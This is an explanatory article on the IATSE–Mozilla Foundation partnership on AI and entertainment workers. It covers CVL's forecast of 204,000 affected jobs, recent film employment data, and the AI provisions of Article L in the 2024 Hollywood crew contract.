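# The Mozilla Foundation and IATSE partnership on AI and entertainment workers

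## What IATSE and the Mozilla Foundation announced in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), the union of behind-the-scenes entertainment workers in the United States and Canada, and the Mozilla Foundation, a technology nonprofit, announced a partnership on artificial intelligence (AI). They intend to study and address AI's effects on entertainment workers. They promise to combine IATSE members' knowledge of their workplaces with Mozilla's expertise in public-interest technology, and they want workers to have "a meaningful voice in how AI is developed and used" (IATSE, 2026). They gave no budget, timetable or list of projects.

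### A crew union and a technology nonprofit

Representatives of stagehands from eleven cities founded IATSE in New York in 1893 and pledged to support each other's efforts to win fair wages and working conditions, according to IATSE's *About Us*. The union now has more than 170,000 members. They work on theatre productions, film and television shoots, broadcasts, concerts and trade shows, and in the shops that supply their equipment and scenery. IATSE is the largest union in the entertainment industry, according to *International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees*, a profile by the Department for Professional Employees of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

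In film and television, IATSE's members hold the jobs "below the line". The phrase comes from production budgets, which list the writers, director, producers and lead actors above a line and nearly everyone else under it. A film can employ hundreds of crew members, whose jobs include camera work, sound mixing, production design, costume design, lighting and logistics, according to a Duke University overview of AI in film production. Editors and visual effects artists are part of the same workforce.

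IATSE's members belong to more than 360 branches, called locals, each of which usually covers one craft or one area. Each local is legally independent, elects its own officers, sets its own dues and negotiates contracts on wages and work rules. The international union coordinates the nationwide agreements, runs training and lobbies governments. A partnership at the international level can therefore reach many workplaces, but the locals would decide for themselves whether to adopt much of what it recommends.

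The union's main tool is collective bargaining, in which workers negotiate through their union for a single contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone in the jobs it covers. In October, visual effects workers at Apple's film and television studio won a first contract with minimum wages, health and retirement benefits, rules on overtime and rest, and protections covering AI (Lang, 2026, *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*). That contract binds one employer, whereas the major studios and streaming services bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). IATSE's current contract with them, the Basic Agreement, runs from 2024 to 2027 and includes an article on AI.

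Crews worry most about generative AI, machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, video, sound, 3D models or computer code. Many below-the-line workers make these things for a living. Duke University describes a fear that studios have good financial reasons to replace crew members with AI instead of giving it to them as a tool, and a belief that the resulting films will be worse.

The Mozilla Foundation grew out of Mozilla, an open-source software project that began in 1998 and whose code anyone may read and reuse. The Foundation followed in 2003. Mozilla is best known for the Firefox browser, but the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that the Foundation owns, is responsible for Firefox. The Foundation itself makes grants, runs campaigns, teaches and does research. According to *Foundation*, an overview on Mozilla's wiki, it has concentrated since 2019 on what it calls trustworthy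 AI, and by 2021 its plans also included closer alliances with other movements. In November 2023 it announced that it was joining nine other philanthropies in a $200 million effort on AI whose priorities included workers' rights (Mozilla Foundation, 2023).

Mozilla has technologists, grant-making experience and a public voice on AI, but no standing on film sets and no members who work on them. IATSE has the members and the contracts, but it created its first post devoted to new technology only in the autumn of 2026. The union needs someone who can examine a piece of software if it wants to argue with a studio about how that software affects an editing department. To learn how AI changes work, Mozilla needs workers who will talk about it, preferably without a manager present.

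### The terms of the announcement

The partnership between IATSE and Mozilla covers film and television production, live events, broadcast and stagecraft, and leaves room for other parts of the industry. It therefore includes many workers whom the studio contract doesn't protect. On 1 December, three days before the announcement, IATSE reported that stagehands at Elsewhere, a music venue in Brooklyn, had won recognition and joined its Local 4. Research on live events might help these stagehands, who get no protection from the AI rules that the union negotiates with film studios.

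The partners then say they will examine how AI systems affect "jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy, and creative work". They define none of these terms, though AI could affect each one differently. A craft can decline while the number of jobs holds steady, for instance if an editor who used to cut scenes now spends the day correcting a machine's cuts. Working conditions might get worse even for people whose jobs and skills are safe, if faster tools lead producers to set shorter deadlines. Privacy is a long-standing concern of Mozilla's but a less usual one in discussions of film crews. It could cover software that monitors people at work, the collection of their files and methods to train AI, or both.

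Besides research, the partners promise to "develop and implement practical approaches" that serve safety, fairness, accountability, transparency and human agency, meaning people's control over what the technology does. The announcement names the same five qualities in describing Mozilla's own work on trustworthy AI. It lists IATSE's priorities separately as worker voice, good union jobs, skill and training, fair treatment and a sustainable industry. It presents the two lists as aligned, and on fairness they plainly are, but they could conflict over employment. A studio could do well on transparency, safety and accountability by disclosing exactly how it uses an AI system, testing the system for safety and keeping a named person responsible for the results. If the studio then needed half as many people in the department, it would do badly on good union jobs. The partners have not said which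 list would take priority in such a case.

"Implement" is the most ambitious word in the text, because neither partner runs a production. Studios, broadcasters, venues and their contractors decide which tools to buy and how to use them. With its existing powers, IATSE can write an approach into a contract, teach it to members, or lobby for a law. Lobbying has worked before. In 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state-level AI protections, IATSE urged its members to write to their senators. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, though with so wide a margin the union can claim only a small part of the credit. Mozilla could pay for or help build software that crews adopt on their own.

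The two organisations' commitments are modest. They say they will combine their expertise, examine the effects of AI, develop and implement approaches, and share more information "as the work develops". An outsider could eventually check each of these, if only by seeing whether anything had appeared. The larger goal of giving workers a voice is described more cautiously, as something the partnership will "help ensure". The idea of building technology for workers appears only in a quotation from IATSE's Jillian Arnold, who says that the two organisations "can" create "worker-centric technologies" and hold technology companies accountable. The joint passages of the announcement contain no promise to build a tool.

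### What the partners left open

The partners name no sum and no funder, and they do not say whether either is paying the other. They name no staff apart from the two officials they quote, and they give no study, method or deadline. Mozilla was more specific in March, when Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montréal, announced its own partnership with Mozilla. That partnership was also meant to grow over time, but Mila and Mozilla described a first project on trust and usability, which included private memory for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user).

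No studio, streaming service, broadcaster or AI company is a party to the partnership. Crew members may speak more freely to researchers whom their employer has not hired, but nobody who controls the tools has agreed to open them to inspection, supply figures on how productions use them, or act on the results. Workers can report what they see of a system, but usually not what data the developer trained it on or what savings the studio expects from it.

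The announcement also does not say who will own the data and the findings, which is a less obvious omission but possibly a more troublesome one. The partnership depends on what members know about their own work. If a researcher records in detail how a lighting programmer prepares a show, the union could use that record in negotiations to demonstrate the skill involved, but a company could also use it to help automate the task. The partners may also disagree about when to publish. A public-interest nonprofit will normally want to publish its research, while a union whose main studio contract ends in 2027 might prefer to hold some findings back until it has finished bargaining. The announcement does not mention the 2027 talks, and the partnership may have no connection to them, but research that starts in December 2026 has little time to influence them.

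No separate Mozilla statement or press report seems to have filled these gaps in the first days after 4 December. The announcement lists only IATSE contacts.

### The reasons that Arnold and Bhorat gave

Ziyaad Bhorat is the Mozilla Foundation's vice president of imagination and strategic growth. His department includes teams called Creative Futures and Counterstructures. He had earlier spoken for the Foundation as a senior adviser, in a press release about its previous assemblies with Hollywood creatives. In support of the new partnership, he argues that nobody should want a few Silicon Valley companies to "control both our imagination and our labor" and so decide what gets made and who gets paid for making it. He adds that most of the technology industry's efforts to bring Hollywood along on AI have gone to "studios and marquee talent", but that the change has to happen below the line.

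That second point is a factual claim about other people's projects, and Bhorat gives no examples, though his argument relies heavily on it. If technology companies have mostly courted executives and stars, a partnership with crews fills a gap. If crews have had other offers, IATSE's choice of Mozilla needs another explanation, such as Mozilla's independence from the firms that sell the leading AI systems.

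In the announcement, Arnold says entertainment workers understand the promise of new technology and also the consequences "when it is introduced without worker input". She objects to the way employers bring technology in, and a studio could in principle address this by consulting its crews early and taking their answers seriously. That would not resolve Bhorat's complaint, because a crew could have a full say over how a production uses an AI system that still belonged to one of the few companies he has in mind. The two positions are compatible, but Arnold's leads towards contract terms, training and consultation, while Bhorat's leads towards alternatives to the dominant companies' products. Worker-centred technology would serve both, which may be why the announcement uses the phrase even though there is no project to develop it yet.

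### Jillian Arnold and her post

Arnold is IATSE's first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Manfredi (2026) reported her appointment on 23 October in *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer*. The union issued its own release three days later, about six weeks before the Mozilla announcement, describing a role focused on emerging technologies and their effect on crafts, jobs and working conditions (IATSE, 2026). She is also expected to take part in contract negotiations, retraining, and federal and state policy, according to a Hollywood Reporter article excerpted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE’s First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved in the Creation*.

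One reason for the post, according to John Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, is that companies employing IATSE members in both the United States and Canada may deploy an AI system in only one of them. Negotiators who know only their own country could miss what an employer is already doing in the other. Lewis wants members in both countries to have the same expert at the bargaining table.

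Arnold is a video engineer and former cinematographer who has worked on the Oscars, the Emmys and the MTV Video Music Awards, and on NASA missions including the landing of the Curiosity rover on Mars. Her website, Mission Critical Media, also lists an Emmy for interactive media for the later Mars InSight landing. In 2020 the members of Local 695, which represents production sound, video and projection workers in Hollywood, elected her as the first woman and the first video engineer to lead the local in its 90 years. They re-elected her in 2023. She chaired the union's subcommittee on AI during the 2024 negotiations with the AMPTP, so she knows the existing contract language firsthand.

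Arnold also spoke to machine-learning researchers about how the below-the-line crafts were handling AI. She gave her talk, *AI in Hollywood* (Arnold, 2024), at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop aimed to foster dialogue between researchers and creative professionals, and IATSE now wants something similar from Mozilla on a larger scale.

At a panel at the University of California, Irvine, which UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script* reported on 8 October 2026, Arnold said that below-the-line workers do not oppose new tools, but that "we refuse to let technology be used to erase the human craft". In the union's release on her appointment, she draws on her experience of innovation that expanded what workers could do. Her principle is clear but hard to apply, because most tools change a craft without erasing it. Software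 that lets one person do the work of three may make the remaining job more skilled and more interesting, but the other two people still lose their jobs. Arnold's principle does not settle such a case. Her answer, as far as she has given one, is that crews should learn the technology and be included when employers decide how to use it.

She wants that seat earlier than unions have usually had it. In *Let's talk about … AI and Washington, D.C*, a column in the Winter 2026 magazine of her local, IATSE Local 695, Arnold argued that workers need a real voice in how AI "is built and deployed". Bargaining with an employer mostly concerns deployment, because someone else has already built the system by then. The column endorses eight principles that the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, published in October 2025. The fifth calls for a formal place for workers in AI research and development.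 The Mozilla partnership seems to be an attempt to put that principle into practice with a willing partner.

Another of the eight principles, on copyright and intellectual property, has no obvious place in the December announcement. The partners mention neither copyright nor training data, although "creative work" and "accountability" are broad enough to include them. Arnold, IATSE's president Matthew Loeb and two colleagues had emphasized copyright and intellectual property in their comments on the federation's draft. They wanted AI developers to obtain consent and pay compensation before training systems on creative work. The lack of an explicit mention matters to an editor or a costume designer whose past work may already be in a training set. Arnold ended her column by giving members her email address and asking them to send her use cases, concerns or contract language.

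## The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs and what has been measured since

IATSE and Mozilla have promised to examine how AI affects entertainment jobs. The Animation Guild, which is IATSE Local 839, and three arts groups have already commissioned a study of that question from CVL Economics, a consulting firm that concentrates on the creative economy. The study, *Future Unscripted*, published in January 2024, forecast that generative AI would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years, a period that is almost over.

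### Who commissioned the forecast and who answered the questions

According to The Animation Guild's website, the other clients were the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. The groups wanted the study partly for bargaining. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, reported that they planned to use it in their upcoming contract negotiations, and Variety described it as preparation for the guild's 2024 talks with the AMPTP. A large estimate is more useful than a small one to a union about to bargain over AI, so it matters how CVL reached its figure. However, the answers came from managers, who had no obvious reason to help the union.

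CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers between 17 November and 22 December 2023: 96 top executives, 100 other senior executives and 104 middle managers. Half worked at companies with at least 500 employees. Film, television and animation companies employed 120 of them, music and sound recording 60, gaming 45, and broadcasting and publishing 30 each. The remaining 15 worked for streaming, social media and other content companies. CVL doesn't explain how it found these people, so firms already interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. It combined the 120 with the 30 from broadcasting for its film and television results. Even if it had chosen those 150 at random, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

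The study's appendix describes the questions but does not reprint the questionnaire. CVL asked each manager which tasks the company had given, or was starting to give, to generative AI. It then asked whether, over the next three years, AI tools would replace job titles in the manager's division, lead the company to consolidate them, or do neither. Managers also estimated the percentage of jobs this would affect and named the occupations they expected it to affect most.

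CVL used the answers to calculate a "displacement score" for each of the six industries and for selected occupations. It supplemented the scores with official employment statistics, growth projections, data on the skills each occupation requires, and job advertisements. It gives no formula for combining these inputs, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. The last step amounts to multiplying an industry's jobs by the share that CVL expected AI to affect. For film, television and animation, 21.4% of 555,000 jobs comes to about 118,500. Gaming adds 52,400 and music 1,800. The total for all six industries is 203,800, or 16.1% of their jobs, including about 31,000 in industries that CVL did not report on separately.

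About a quarter of the total is therefore in video games. The 118,500 figure is more relevant to IATSE, but it also includes writers, office staff and others the union doesn't represent.

### Why an affected job may survive

CVL counted a job as affected if AI would take over enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio automates half the work of each of its two sound editors and merges their jobs, two jobs are affected and one is lost. If it instead gives an illustrator a new title and different duties, one job is affected and none is lost. CVL acknowledges in its conclusion that 204,000 affected jobs would not necessarily mean 204,000 lost ones, but elsewhere it uses "disrupted", "displaced" and "adversely affected" interchangeably. Moneywise later wrote that AI "could eliminate over 200,000 jobs" by the end of 2026, apparently repeating the CVL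 forecast without its qualification.

CVL also did not estimate how many new jobs AI would create, although 94% of the managers expected new roles or titles. It left out freelancers and gig workers because official payroll data miss them. CVL says about 29% of work in the arts, design, entertainment and media is self-employment or something like it. The number of people affected could therefore be well above 204,000, while the net loss of jobs could be well below it.

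In another much-noticed finding, CVL reports that 75% of "survey respondents" indicated that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. CVL gives the number of respondents in its charts, but not for this result. If it means all 300, then 225 managers reported such cuts, but only about 75 worked at firms with a generative AI programme in place. Including firms that were still planning or starting one raises that number to 214, still fewer than 225. Some managers may have been thinking of employees who used ChatGPT on their own. Or CVL may have asked only the 214, in which case the 75% would be about 160 people, just over half the sample.

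Other answers are hard to reconcile with the high figure. Only 36% of the managers at those 214 firms reported that AI had reduced the need for certain skills. Almost two-thirds of all respondents expected AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in the next three years, a smaller share than had apparently seen similar changes already. It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of entertainment companies had cut staff because of AI by the end of 2023.

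Managers choose the tools and decide how many people to hire, so a survey of them is reasonable evidence of what companies intended. It is weaker evidence of what the tools could do, because an executive may know what a sound department costs without knowing how its editors spend the day. Most of these managers also had little experience to draw on. CVL would have needed payroll records to find out whether the cuts happened.

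### Film and television employment since the forecast

The closest official measure is the monthly number of payroll jobs in film and video production, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). It fell 19%, from 227,800 in December 2023, when CVL finished its survey, to a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026. That is close to the 21.4% of film and television jobs that CVL expected AI to affect, but the similarity may be misleading.

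The resemblance is probably a coincidence. CVL forecast how many jobs would be affected, while the official figure is the number of jobs that exist. CVL also started from 555,000 jobs, whereas production and cinemas together had about 345,000 at the time, so its definition of the industry must be much broader and probably includes broadcasting. The resemblance also depends on the month chosen, since a comparison with January 2026 instead of February gives a fall of only 12%.

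The timing is a bigger problem for attributing the decline to AI. Production employment peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and had fallen by 61,300 by the end of 2023, more than it has fallen since. About 35,700 of those jobs were lost in January 2023 alone, before the writers' and actors' strikes and only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for generative AI to have caused the loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics names the strikes as a contributor to the downward trend since 2023.

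Local figures show the same trend. *All Employees*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives yearly average employment in film and sound recording in Los Angeles County. FRED has matching series for California and New York City. Its national index, *Employment for Information*, covers film and video and includes the self-employed, whom the payroll figures leave out.

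| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, jobs | 149,900 | 109,800 | 109,600 | 101,100 | −33% |
| California, jobs | 172,300 | 131,900 | 131,500 | 123,300 | −28% |
| New York City, jobs | 55,400 | 43,200 | 47,300 | 44,200 | −20% |
| United States, index (2017 = 100) | 100.0 | 92.1 | 85.3 | 84.1 | −16% |

Los Angeles lost 48,800 jobs in three years, more than four-fifths of them between 2022 and 2023. Employment in the rest of California stayed at about 22,000. AI tools are also sold in San Francisco and San Diego, so such a local loss suggests that something about the Los Angeles industry caused it. This evidence is not conclusive, because all four series include cinemas. Cinema employment has been fairly steady since mid-2022, and cinemas probably make up more of the industry outside Los Angeles.

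The decline has continued more slowly in 2026. Film and sound recording had 337,400 jobs nationally in March, down from 350,700 a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). The preliminary figure for October was 328,400, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. In Los Angeles, film and sound recording lost 4,000 jobs in April, the California Employment Development Department (2026) found. In an article about studios' investment in AI, the human resources publication People Matters cited the department's figure of 6,700 jobs lost over the year to May. The state's figures do not include reasons for the change.

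Recent job counts can also be revised substantially. In December 2025, FRED showed between 111,000 and 114,000 film and sound jobs in Los Angeles for each month from May to September. Four months later, the average for the whole of 2025 was 101,100, which implies a downward revision larger than the year's reported loss. The industry's national unemployment rate is even less reliable. It rose from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, while the preliminary job count also rose. The rate comes from a survey of households, few of which include a film worker, so one month's figure can't support any claim, including one about AI.

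### What studios have been hiring for

In late June 2026, the Los Angeles Times collected public job advertisements from the top Hollywood studios using a web scraper it had built with the AI tool Claude Code. Bahamonde reported in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (2026) that about 30 of some 250 vacancies, roughly one in eight, were related to AI.

Disney, Netflix and Amazon were seeking people for creative work, including visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*. Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony appeared to be using AI for marketing, distribution and audience research. Some of the 30 jobs had little to do with automating anyone's work. Three at Disney, for example, concerned content security, such as preventing piracy. None involved building AI to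 write scripts or play characters. Semafor highlighted a Netflix advertisement for a "Manager, Generative Workflows", a title that suggests the company expects to use generative AI tools routinely.

Studios are evidently investing in the kinds of work that CVL's managers expected AI to change. But the count covers only posts open on studio payrolls at one time, with no earlier count to compare it with, and productions usually hire their crews separately for each project. Hiring an AI manager at Netflix might eventually lead an outside effects company to employ fewer compositors, the artists who combine separate images into one shot. We can't tell from the advertisement how many fewer, or whether the manager will instead get more shots from the same team.

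### What crew members have told researchers

There is less research on the workers themselves. The Animation Guild surveyed its members in March 2024, and 67% of respondents did not feel favourably about generative AI in the workplace, while 61% were extremely concerned about their job prospects, according to Animation Magazine. The magazine doesn't give the number of respondents, and worried members may have been more likely to reply. Two months later, the research firm HarrisX ran an online survey for Variety's research service. In that survey, 55% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years, and another 29% expected a minor one. Variety's account doesn't specify whether the respondents worked in the industry.

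Gaskell interviewed seven people who work in British animation. They mostly saw AI as a tool that helps with ideas and technical tasks but still needs human collaborators to produce good work. They also thought it was making an insecure occupation even less secure. Seven interviews can't establish how common that view is, but they show how a worker might welcome a tool and fear its consequences, which a question about favourable feelings can't capture.

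All of these people were asked to give opinions rather than to record their hours or jobs. The guild's survey is also nearly three years old. No later survey of a broad sample of IATSE's crews seems to be public, although Mozilla has surveyed participants in its own Los Angeles programme. This gap is surprising for such a large union, and a partnership could fill it without any studio's permission.

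### Concept artists, sound editors and grips

An average for the whole industry would conceal large differences between crafts. Concept artists draw characters, places and objects before anyone builds or films them, and image generators produce something similar from a written prompt. In CVL's survey, 39% of the film and broadcasting managers expected AI to affect character and environment design, but only 15% predicted displacement for storyboard artists and illustrators, who do closely related work. Many managers evidently thought that AI could change this kind of work without displacing the people who do it. Hannan reported in *AI & the Film Industry* (2026) that Martin Scorsese has backed an AI image company and used its product to storyboard his new film. That could have taken work from a storyboard artist, unless Scorsese would otherwise have sketched the shots himself.

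Sound editors select, clean and assemble dialogue and effects. About a third of the same managers predicted displacement for them, which put them among the most exposed crafts. Skywalker Sound, Disney's audio post-production unit, later seemed to be recruiting people to build its own AI models for soundtracks, for separating voices and for transferring the qualities of one voice to another. For the 2024 film *The Brutalist*, the editor Dávid Jancsó recorded Hungarian speech that an AI system then used to adjust the two leads' accents, according to Hannan. Whether that replaced paid work depends on what the production would have done otherwise, such as paying for more recording sessions or accepting the accents.

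CVL found that jobs for sound designers fell by 3% between 2017 and 2022, while employers became less likely to ask for AI skills in those roles. Researchers who started measuring in 2023 might attribute to AI a decline that began before the tools arrived.

Grips build and move the equipment that supports cameras and shapes light on a set. Neither they nor stagehands appear in CVL's lists of exposed jobs, understandably, since software can't move equipment. But it can reduce the need to move it. Ben Affleck's company InterPositive, since sold to Netflix, set out to build tools that fix lighting and generate missing shots. If a production generates a shot that it would once have gone back to film, the grips lose a day's pay even though no machine does their job. Lucas Vandenberg, who runs an agency that makes AI video advertisements, told Moneywise that work which used to need a shoot and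 an editing team is "already gone". He has an interest in this being true because he sells the alternative. Still, AI can eliminate work without performing it, and a survey that covers only the tasks AI can perform will miss this. Stagehands at a concert are better protected, since the audience has paid to see a live performance.

### Why AI's share of the losses is hard to isolate

Hollywood was shrinking for other reasons throughout the period. Studios had competed to make programmes for their streaming services, then cut back when the spending proved unsustainable. Otis College (2026), a Los Angeles art school that publishes a regular report on California's creative economy, calls this a boom and bust in production budgets and concludes that AI "is not the main cause of recent job losses". Otis says Los Angeles suffers more than other places when budgets fall because it employs more people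 on each production.

That conclusion fits the dates, but AI could account for a fifth of the losses, or more, without being the main cause. Otis also reports that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025 while support jobs disappeared, which would be odd if AI were replacing artists. But this estimate comes from a statistical forecast that combines several methods, not a count of workers, and it includes designers and photographers outside entertainment. It also isn't clear whether a grip would count as a creative professional or a support worker. Sony Pictures is among the report's sponsors, which doesn't discredit the research but is relevant to the question of why studios employ fewer people.

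Company announcements don't separate the causes either. In June 2025, Disney laid off several hundred film and television employees in marketing, publicity, casting, development and corporate finance. Buckley (2025) described the layoffs as part of a cost-cutting drive that had lasted several years, with studios releasing fewer films. The Ankler's *Hollywood's $10B in Cuts Loom* (2026) reported that Disney, Skydance and Netflix were still making cuts in November 2026. Pressure to cut costs gives a studio a stronger motive to try AI, so the two causes can't be treated as alternatives. At the Irvine panel in October, the media scholar Miranda Banks said AI "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush" (reported by the UCI School of Social Ecology). Executives also have reasons to avoid mentioning AI, since audiences and unions object to it.

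Productions also move, which complicates measuring AI's effect on jobs. If a series moves from Los Angeles to Georgia, California loses the jobs, but the national total may stay the same. If it moves to Toronto, the United States loses the jobs, but IATSE may not, because it has Canadian members. A researcher who looked only at Los Angeles would count the jobs as lost in both cases and might attribute some of the losses to AI.

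Automation should raise productivity by letting an industry produce more with fewer hours of work. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2023 increase probably didn't come from a technological breakthrough. Strikes halted production for months that year, while studios and cinemas kept earning money from films that crews had finished earlier. Hours worked fell by about 15%, and output rose slightly.

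### The data a union and an outside partner would need

The most useful data to start with would be hours worked, broken down by craft and production. Suppose picture editors in one city work on 100 productions a year and each production takes 10,000 hours of editing, for a total of a million hours. Three years later there are 70 productions and each takes 9,000 hours, for a total of 630,000. Of the 370,000 hours lost, 300,000 were lost because there were 30 fewer productions, and 70,000 because each remaining production needed less editing. Unless AI contributed to the drop in productions, it can explain at most the 70,000, and smaller budgets or shorter seasons might explain part of that.

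The union is well placed to assemble such figures. Film employers commonly pay into union health and pension plans according to hours worked, so the union should already have much of the record, though privacy rules may limit its use. Researchers would have to add each production's budget, length, number of shooting days and location, including where it sent its post-production work. The figures should go back to 2021 or earlier to cover the streaming boom and what followed.

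They would also need to know which productions used AI, for what task and from what date. This is the hardest part, because employers hold the information and none has joined the partnership. Crew members could report what they used themselves, but an assistant editor may not know that an outside company automated the effects shots. Mozilla's technologists could help define what counts as AI, which is not obvious because software makers keep adding it to programs editors have used for years.

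With both sets of records, a researcher could compare crafts on the same productions. A streaming cutback reduces work for both grips and sound editors, but AI so far does more of the sound editors' work than the grips'. If sound editors' hours fell faster than grips' hours on productions that adopted AI, but not on similar productions that didn't, AI would be a plausible explanation. The comparison would understate the effect if using AI also led to fewer shooting days, and so less work for grips. It would overstate the effect if the productions that adopted AI were already trying hardest to save money, which is likely enough that the budget data would be essential.

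Records of hours worked don't include people who were never hired. CVL expected the losses to fall mainly on entry-level jobs, where people learn the trade, and a department could keep all its senior editors but stop hiring assistants. To detect this, the partners would have to record seniority and survey the same workers repeatedly, including freelancers and people who had left the industry. Survey questions should cover events, such as how many days someone worked, which tasks a tool took over and whether an employer stopped offering them work. IATSE will want the answers for both bargaining and research, since its contract has rules on displacement and the union can hardly invoke them without evidence that AI displaced someone.

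## What the 2024 Hollywood crew contract says about AI

Those rules are in Article L, which IATSE and the AMPTP added to the Basic Agreement in 2024. The agreement covers roughly 45,000 film and television workers in 13 West Coast locals. IATSE (2024) announced that July that members had approved it with 85.9% of their votes. It runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027, according to *2024 Jeffords Rules* (2024), the Directors Guild of America's guide to Hollywood work rules. Under Article L, studios may require crews to use AI. In return, they must give crews some consultation, training, legal protection and information, but they make no promise about the number of jobs.

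### The definitions

The Editors Guild, IATSE's Local 700, publishes the contract's full text. Article L defines AI as the ability of a machine-based system to solve problems or perform tasks through analysis and logic, and to improve as it analyses more data. An "AI System" is any system that uses AI as a core function. The article defines generative AI in the usual way. It also covers any technology that fits these definitions but goes by another name.

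The phrase "core function" could be hard to apply to some software. An image generator plainly qualifies, but an editing program with one AI feature among hundreds may not. Studios may also continue to use older digital tools in line with their past practice, including "traditional AI" that performs specific functions such as computer-generated imagery, visual effects and sound effects. A visual effects artist may find it hard to tell where past practice ends, since the software changes every year.

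Article L has no definition of "prompt" or "displacement", although its one direct protection for jobs depends on both.

### What studios may require and what they owe

In the contract, a "producer" is the company that employs the crew, usually a studio. A producer may require employees to use any AI system, or the output of one, in their work. Employees who do so remain under the union contract, so a producer can't take a lighting programmer off union terms by giving her an AI tool to supervise. If the producer agrees to use an employee's own AI system, the two must negotiate a reasonable reimbursement.

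The main limit on this right is that a producer will not require an employee to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". This is narrower than a ban on displacing people with AI, because it covers only prompts that the studio requires. It would not cover an illustrator asked to clean up finished AI-generated images that the studio bought from an outside company, since she wouldn't be writing prompts, or one who volunteered to use an image generator.

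Studios can also forbid AI. Employees must follow their studio's policies on matters such as privacy, security and copyright, and the studio can require them to ask permission before using an AI system. It can reject anything they make with AI, for instance because it might not be able to copyright the result. The studio must give employees these policies and send any written ones to the international union.

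An employee whose studio orders her to use AI can ask to discuss the decision. The studio must then consult her if "the requirements of production allow time", but it doesn't have to change the decision. Time is short on most productions. Article L doesn't specify who decides whether there is enough, but in practice it will usually be the studio.

The contract protects workers more firmly against legal claims. If a copyright owner sues over an image that an illustrator generated with AI for a film, the studio must defend her and cover the liability. She can lose this protection if her gross negligence or wilful misconduct contributed to the harm, if she broke a policy that the studio had given her, or if she failed to disclose her use of AI. She must also notify the studio of the claim immediately and cooperate in the defence.

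Both sides agreed that training is the preferred response to the effects of new technology. A joint committee had to meet within 90 days of ratification, by mid-October 2024. It is to design programmes that teach people to operate AI systems in their present jobs or to move to other jobs under the contract. The negotiators left the funding open. In place of a funding clause, the signed contract has only a bracketed note, "Discussion of funding mechanism for training", with the initials of two training funds. Matthew Loeb, the union's president, signed that text on 3 November 2025, fifteen months after the contract took effect.

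A studio needs an employee's consent before it scans her face or voice for use in a film. The studio must describe the intended use in reasonable detail and obtain a separate signature or initials. It may not make consent a condition of employment. The union must receive a copy of the consent form before the employee does.

This clause protects a person's likeness but not her way of working. Members of the Set Designers Council, a craft committee of the Art Directors Guild (IATSE Local 800), complained about this before the vote. They wrote that actors had won control over digital copies of themselves, but designers had no protections for their "individual processes" of designing, illustrating and building models, according to TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract*. Nothing in Article L would stop a studio from training an AI system on a set designer's drawings.

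### Briefings and arbitration

Article L provides for regular meetings, at the international union's request, so that the union knows about AI systems it may want to object to. At least twice a year, the industry as a whole must discuss its current and intended uses of AI, but only "to the extent that such information has been made publicly available". Each company must also meet the union every quarter and identify any significant new AI technology it is using or intends to use that may affect covered workers.

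The quarterly meetings are more useful to the union but much more restricted. At most eight union representatives may attend. They must come from the groups of workers that the agenda concerns, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement. The two sides may discuss how much AI has affected jobs, as well as bias, retraining, and safety around robots and self-driving vehicles. However, the company is only required to identify the technology, not to bring figures on jobs.

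Studios have a legitimate reason to keep their plans secret, because a rival could profit from them, but the people most affected may learn nothing. For example, if a representative learned in March that a studio intended to automate its storyboards in September, the wording of the confidentiality agreement might prevent her from warning the storyboard artists.

If the union believes a studio has violated Article L, it can take the claim to arbitration, where a neutral person makes a binding decision. The arbitrator can award compensation but can't issue an injunction, and has no authority to "prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System" or its output. A studio could therefore lose a case, pay the workers it displaced and keep the system. Paying their lost wages would cancel the savings, but the studio would have to pay only if the union discovered and proved the violation, so a studio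 that expected to lose one such case in five would still save money overall.

### The older rules on technological change

A sideletter, a supplementary agreement in letter form, adds two kinds of protection. The first requires the studio to negotiate with the union, on request, over the impact of AI on covered workers "as required by law". In its summary for members, the union described this as a general requirement with "very limited exceptions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal*. However, the studio doesn't have to agree to anything in those negotiations.

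The second comes from clauses on "Technological Change" that many West Coast locals already had in their contracts. The sideletter extends these clauses to the locals that lacked them, for any technological change caused by introducing an AI system. IATSE Local 729's *Agreement of August 1, 2018* (2020), the contract for set painters and sign writers, contains such a clause and refers to identical ones in other locals' contracts. A 2024 IATSE contract from the AMPTP still lists an article with the same title in its contents, although the details may have changed since 2018.

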